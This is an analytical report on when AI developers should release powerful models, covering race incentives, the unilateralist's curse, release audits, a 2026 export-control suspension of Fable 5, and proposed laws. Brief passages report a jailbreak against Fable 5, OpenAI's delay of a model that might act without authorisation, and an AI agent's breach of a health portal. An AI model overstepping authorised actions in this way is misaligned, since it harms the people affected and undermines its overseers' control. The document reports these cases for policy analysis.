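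Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 8 a month from exclusive access and would earn 6 from general sale, while general sale would be worth an extra 10 a month to everyone else, after subtracting the harm from misuse. The company prefers to wait, although waiting leaves the world a net 8 a month worse off. Now suppose instead that general sale would earn the company 12 a month but leave everyone else 15 a month worse off. The company prefers to release, and the world loses a net 11 a month. A company's profit alone is therefore not enough to determine whether it will release too early or too late.

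### Open release and the leader's room to pause

Openness can make a race closer. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same code and algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, and more of them end up near the front. He imagines that a leader needs six months to make a finished system safe. A leader that is a year ahead can do this work and stay in first place, but if it is only two months ahead, doing the work would let a less careful developer overtake it. A small lead could also disappear if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

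According to Amodei, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader that paused for six months would probably lose its lead. Bostrom thinks openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and he particularly favours sharing safety techniques.

Open models may also make racing less profitable. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* assumes that customers pay a closed developer only for what its model offers beyond the best free one. Suppose the free model is worth 50 to customers, the developer's current model 70 and its planned successor 90. The successor would raise revenue from 20 to 40, a gain of 20. If someone releases a free model worth 80, the successor would raise revenue only from 0 to 10, which halves the reward for building it. But a company with large debts or spending commitments cannot survive without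 revenue, so it might race harder to stay in business.

Developers that are behind have the most to gain from opening their models. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) assume that each developer cares about its progress minus that of its best rival:

pay-off = own progress − best rival's progress

Outsiders improve an open model, but rivals can learn from it too. A developer therefore opens its model only if doing so adds at least as much to its own progress as to its best rival's. Suppose a developer's progress is at 70 and the leader's is at 100. If opening the developer's model would add 5 to its own progress and 2 to the leader's, the gap would shrink from 30 to 27, so the developer opens it. The leader stays closed if opening its own model would add 5 to its progress but 8 to its closest rival's.

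This fits the behaviour of the Chinese developers that published weights in 2026. Mladenovic and colleagues measure the benefit to society as total scientific progress, with no deduction for misuse, and the developer's calculation also leaves out harm to people attacked using the published weights. Their model therefore explains why a developer might publish weights, but it cannot show that publication is good for the world.

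### One optimist among ten

Developers with no interest in profit could still release too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want the best for everyone but who each judge separately, with some error, whether an action is good. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens, as Joliot did in 1939.

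If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging a release, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misjudges it is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so they will often make the same mistakes. If their errors always coincided, the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were. The 65% figure is therefore too high for ten developers who judge alike, but it also leaves out commercial pressure, which raises the chance.

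Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- **Deliberation.** Developers share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not be possible if the evidence is itself dangerous.
- **Discounting one's own judgement.** A developer asks what is probably true if it is the only one that thinks the release is safe. To keep the group's risk at 10%, each of ten developers would have to cut its own error rate to about 1%.
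- **Deference.** Developers follow a law, an agreed decision-maker or a majority vote, even if they privately disagree. With independent errors of 10%, the chance that at least six of ten would wrongly vote for release is about 1 in 7,000. Developers that cannot talk to each other can each try to predict how the vote would go.

Biologists coordinated a similar delay in 1974, when they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

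The same arithmetic applies when one actor can block something useful. If ten companies must all consent before hospitals get a flaw-finding model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the hospitals would go without it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the UN Security Council. Letting any worried developer stop a release would therefore replace a bias toward release with a bias toward delay, whereas a majority vote guards against both.

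The main objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support their principle. Many advances came from people who defied their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that some defiance may have been useful in the past because pressure to conform was strong.

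I think the objection has less force for AI releases, because developers are under commercial pressure to release and there is little sign that they conform too much. It has more force against a norm that would stop researchers from reporting a developer's mistakes.

### The September calls and the lawsuit

Several of these remedies require competitors to talk to each other, which can be a legal problem. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users.

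*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that rivals harm consumers when they agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them, because subscriptions become less valuable. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement that mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

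According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation. They object only to a private agreement. But the race models predict that companies will find it hardest to stop alone. The kind of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe might avoid the conflict, since each firm could watch the other's progress and decide for itself.

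Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The plaintiffs have a point about accountability, because companies that agree on a pace in private could also use the agreement to protect their profits, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were doing so.

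The companies' behaviour after 12 September does not look like a firm agreement to stop releasing models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, and Anthropic later postponed a training run, but these were separate decisions made for separate reasons. The companies' release decisions are weak evidence about how fast they were developing models, because a company can release a finished model while slowing work on the next one.

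### Is delay a form of marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises the product's power. People suspected OpenAI of doing this when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is still unsure whether that was a marketing gimmick, but leans towards thinking the company was really worried. He finds Mythos easier to judge, because he thinks a company that gives up so much revenue must have a good reason.

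The lost revenue is good but not conclusive evidence. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, according to Mint, and investors might value a reputation for both power and responsibility more than a few months of sales. The loss would also be smaller than it looks if the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

Outside tests are better evidence, because the model would probably have failed them if Anthropic's claims were empty. AISI's results and Mozilla's repairs both support Anthropic's account, although Claude's inflated severity ratings made some of the early numbers sound worse than they were. The model did have the capability, and Anthropic probably welcomed the publicity.

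A developer's motive for delaying a release matters less for long-run risk than what people did with the extra time. Mozilla's users are safer whether or not the announcement also attracted investors. Motive is more useful for predicting the next delay, because a company that delays for publicity will stop when delays no longer impress anyone. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing, because the company had to admit that its model might do things nobody had authorised.

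## Who should decide how long to wait, and by what test?

A developer can set in advance what will end a delay: a date, a threshold for the model's capability or safeguards, or a milestone such as the share of known flaws that maintainers have patched. These tests can produce very different release dates, as Anthropic's hold on Mythos-class models shows. A 90-day limit would have ended the hold on 6 July. Anthropic ended it for the public on 9 June, when it judged its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5. If it had required patches for half the flaws it reported, the hold would still have been in place in November, when Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight.

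### A date, a threshold or a milestone

Anyone can check a fixed release date, and a company that misses it has to explain why. But the date can arrive before defenders have repaired anything, and attackers can plan around it.

A threshold tracks the danger more closely than a date does. However, Commey points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that two equally capable models may call for different release policies if attackers can more easily find a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can start using one sooner. A threshold also depends on a reliable test, and in February 2026 Anthropic found that it could not confidently rule out some dangers in Claude Opus 4.6. When the threshold concerns safeguards, the developer also usually assesses its own work.

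Commey prefers milestones for defender-first releases. His examples are tested patches, protected assets, coverage of open-source dependencies, and support for organisations that could not otherwise deploy a fix. These measure most directly what the delay is meant to achieve, but the last repairs usually take longest, so a demanding milestone lets the slowest maintainers block the release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model today would cause 100 units of harm through unpatched flaws. Each month of delay lets defenders remove a fifth of the remaining harm but deprives the public of benefits worth 10 units. The first month of waiting prevents 20 units of harm, the fourth about 10.2 and the fifth about 8.2. The developer should therefore release after four months, although about 41% of the original harm is still possible. Waiting until defenders had removed 90% of the harm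 would take 11 months, and the extra seven months would prevent about 32 more units of harm but deprive the public of benefits worth 70.

The three tests probably work better together. A safeguard threshold can set the minimum for any release, and a milestone can define what the delay is meant to achieve. A date can then force the developer to publish its progress and decide again whether to release.

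### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on thresholds. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Commey describes it, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger evaluations, deployment safeguards and security. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level. These thresholds determine when precautions begin, but the company still decides when those precautions are sufficient.

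In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) acknowledged that such commitments were often vague, thinly justified and explicitly provisional. He defended them as early versions that companies could test and improve, since mature risk management might take decades to develop. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. Revising commitments is a reasonable way to learn, but it also lets a company rewrite a promise just when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, partly because it saw little use in stopping alone.

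Some promises explicitly depend on what competitors do. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". A developer could also reserve the right to relax its safeguards once a rival releases a comparable model.

The argument for a clause like that rests on marginal risk. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, refusing it mainly inconveniences defenders. But a rival's model with a similar test score may refuse the requests that matter to attackers, or may be too expensive for most of them to run. The clause could also spread one company's mistake, because the first developer to misjudge a release would give all the others permission to follow. A safer version would cover only the specific requests that attackers can already get answered elsewhere, and would require an outside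 tester to confirm this first.

### Commey's release audit

Commey proposes that anyone who claims that restriction gains time, or that release helps the public, should first complete an "actor-delay and marginal-empowerment audit". The reviewer sets a time horizon, names each affected group and lists its possible substitutes. They then estimate how much capability the release would add for each group and how effectively the group would turn it into harm or protection. The reviewer must also state which protections defenders can deploy, and by when.

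For example, a developer might be deciding whether to open a flaw-finding AI model to everyone or restrict it for another six months. In Commey's model, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t months is e^(−t/w), where w is its average wait in months. Multiplying that chance by the harm or protection the group would produce with the AI model over six months gives the effect of release. All the inputs here are invented.

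| Group | Likely substitute | Average wait | Chance of still having none after 6 months | Effect of full use | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Its own model | None | 0% | 30 harm | 0 |
| Skilled criminal gang | Stolen access or a rival's weights | 6 months | 37% | 40 harm | 15 harm |
| Unskilled attackers | Very little | 60 months | 90% | 20 harm | 18 harm |
| Volunteer maintainers | A later open model | 12 months | 61% | 50 protection | 30 protection |
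| Hospital security teams | A later commercial product | 24 months | 78% | 10 protection | 8 protection |

Giving everyone hosted access adds 38 units of protection and 33 of harm, so it narrowly passes the test. If the developer published the weights and the permanent loss of control added another 10 units of harm, the release would fail by 5. Filters could improve the case for hosted access, but only if they blocked more harm than protection.

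The audit also has to include the conditions for reopening the decision. Commey lists new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. If the gang in the example stole an equivalent model and nothing else changed, release would add only 18 units of harm, and even open weights would pass the test by 10 units. If the maintainers instead had no time to use the model, their 30 units of protection would disappear and both forms of release would fail.

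The numbers would be guesses at first, since nobody has measured most of them. An audit would still show which guess the decision depends on, and outsiders could check that guess later. But the developer should not complete the audit alone because, as Commey notes, it may profit from either too much restriction or too much openness.

### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to an AI model after its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says an export-control order arrived on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

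Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government's letter gave no technical details that could contradict its account.

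The legal basis was also weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chip-making equipment going to China. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, yet applied to foreign nationals from any country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

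Even if Commerce could control the models themselves, it is doubtful that using one counts as an export, because a customer sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights. Under Commerce's own 2016 rule, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could argue that customers might distil the model from its answers, but the rules exclude ordinary compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out its source code. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote on X that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, Gizmodo reported. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

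Commerce allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again in late June, then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the company introduced another safeguard against jailbreaks, and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

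The order therefore produced some security work, though American defenders lost the models too. It also showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours. But nobody had announced a test that Fable 5 had to pass, so companies could learn little from the case about how to avoid another suspension beyond staying on good terms with the Commerce Department.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary route

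The government took a softer approach to OpenAI. While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but told reporters that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers.

Because this was a request, OpenAI had no licence to apply for and no order to challenge in court. It could in principle have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose access to its best products overnight. Informal pressure may be quicker than regulation and less disruptive than a ban, but it obscures who is responsible for the delay.

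The government's other measures were voluntary as well. Before the Fable order, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to advanced models. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The checks may improve release decisions, but the accord created no new legal duties.

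### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are transparency laws. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, such laws aim to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report critical incidents. He supported this approach while the risks were still unclear, because detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. By June 2026, he thought transparency was no longer enough.

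Disclosure lets outsiders compare a release with what the company said it would do. It works less well if the company keeps its real standards in another document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that developers could write risk reports that satisfy a law without revealing much.

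The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of this duty uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident involving the software library RubyGems in May 2026, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. An incident report comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it could be one of Commey's triggers for reopening a decision.

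Rules about products don't easily cover internal use. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his November proposal would also require an assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. That would matter a great deal for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used for weeks before the public announcement.

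### Telling the government early

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a reporting system based on an idea from software security. Developers and others who discover a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator before the public learned of it. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass important ones to the agencies responsible for defence in each field, which could then investigate and prepare countermeasures.

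Early reporting could lengthen the preparation period without delaying anyone's release. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview to find flaws in February 2026, but the government did not announce its Gold Eagle clearinghouse until July. An early report could have given officials about five months to hire staff and agree on priorities, though they might not have used the time.

Vague definitions could also overwhelm the coordinator with reports. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies may report too much to avoid liability, as has happened with child abuse material. Companies may also report too little if they are unsure that the law protects them. A narrow list of reportable results would help, such as a model completing a specified network attack without human assistance. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* covers only US companies and agencies, so a capability developed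 abroad could still arrive without warning.

### A compulsory wait and tests before release

Amodei's November proposal would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future frontier models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, so its length would depend on a judgement about safety as well as a set period. The public could use the model in the meantime, so the rule need not widen the gap between internal and public capabilities.

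A regulator would have to decide which research counts as making models more capable. Work on better ways to supervise AI agents, for example, might also make the agents more useful for research. Anthropic exempts safety research from its own 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research qualifies.

Amodei also wants to require testing by qualified third parties for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported this proposal two days before the Fable order. Anthropic later said it still supported giving the government this power, but only if it was used through a transparent legal process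 with clear technical standards.

Someone also has to decide what happens when tests are late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, so how well the rule worked would depend on CAISI's staffing. If five developers each released six models a year and each evaluation took one team six weeks, CAISI would need at least four teams to keep up. If models had to wait for overdue tests instead, an understaffed agency could hold up useful releases indefinitely.

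Open weights need a stricter test because nobody can recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes tiers based on how an open model compares with the closed frontier. Commey's audit suggests also considering who could run the model and what they can already use. A regulator could also require a period of hosted access before the weights are published. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after its hosted launch, while OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it. Neither interval is an obvious standard, but even 11 days was enough for AISI and CAISI to run tests. Such tests can prevent harm only if the developer is willing or obliged to change its plans in response.

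### Capture, secrecy and enforcement abroad

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has thought hard about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his other concern, that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep competitors out. In his June essay, Amodei does ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a compute threshold would exempt most small companies. But the Fable order shows why Le Pogam's first concern is serious. An agency with the power to delay a release should have to publish its test, give reasons and face prompt review in court.

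Some secrecy is unavoidable because details of an unpatched flaw or a working jailbreak would help attackers. A regulator could still publish which test a model failed and show the details to independent experts. Verifying a company's own delay is harder. Embedded evaluators might confirm when training began or whether staff used a restricted model, but thezvi reports that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

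No US rule can stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. Commey points out that US chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot prevent the release of finished ones. China's rules for public AI services likewise give it no power over copies abroad. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

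Amodei wrote that US frontier models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait before using each new model for research would delay superintelligence by about four months. If Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. The loss may be smaller, because Chinese developers would have weaker US models to distil and could also face the tighter chip controls Amodei wants. A US wait would give much less protection against a capability that Chinese developers can already reproduce, such as writing browser exploits.

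Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that legislation may move once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than a waiting period, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Cooperation with China has begun on a smaller scale, with steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
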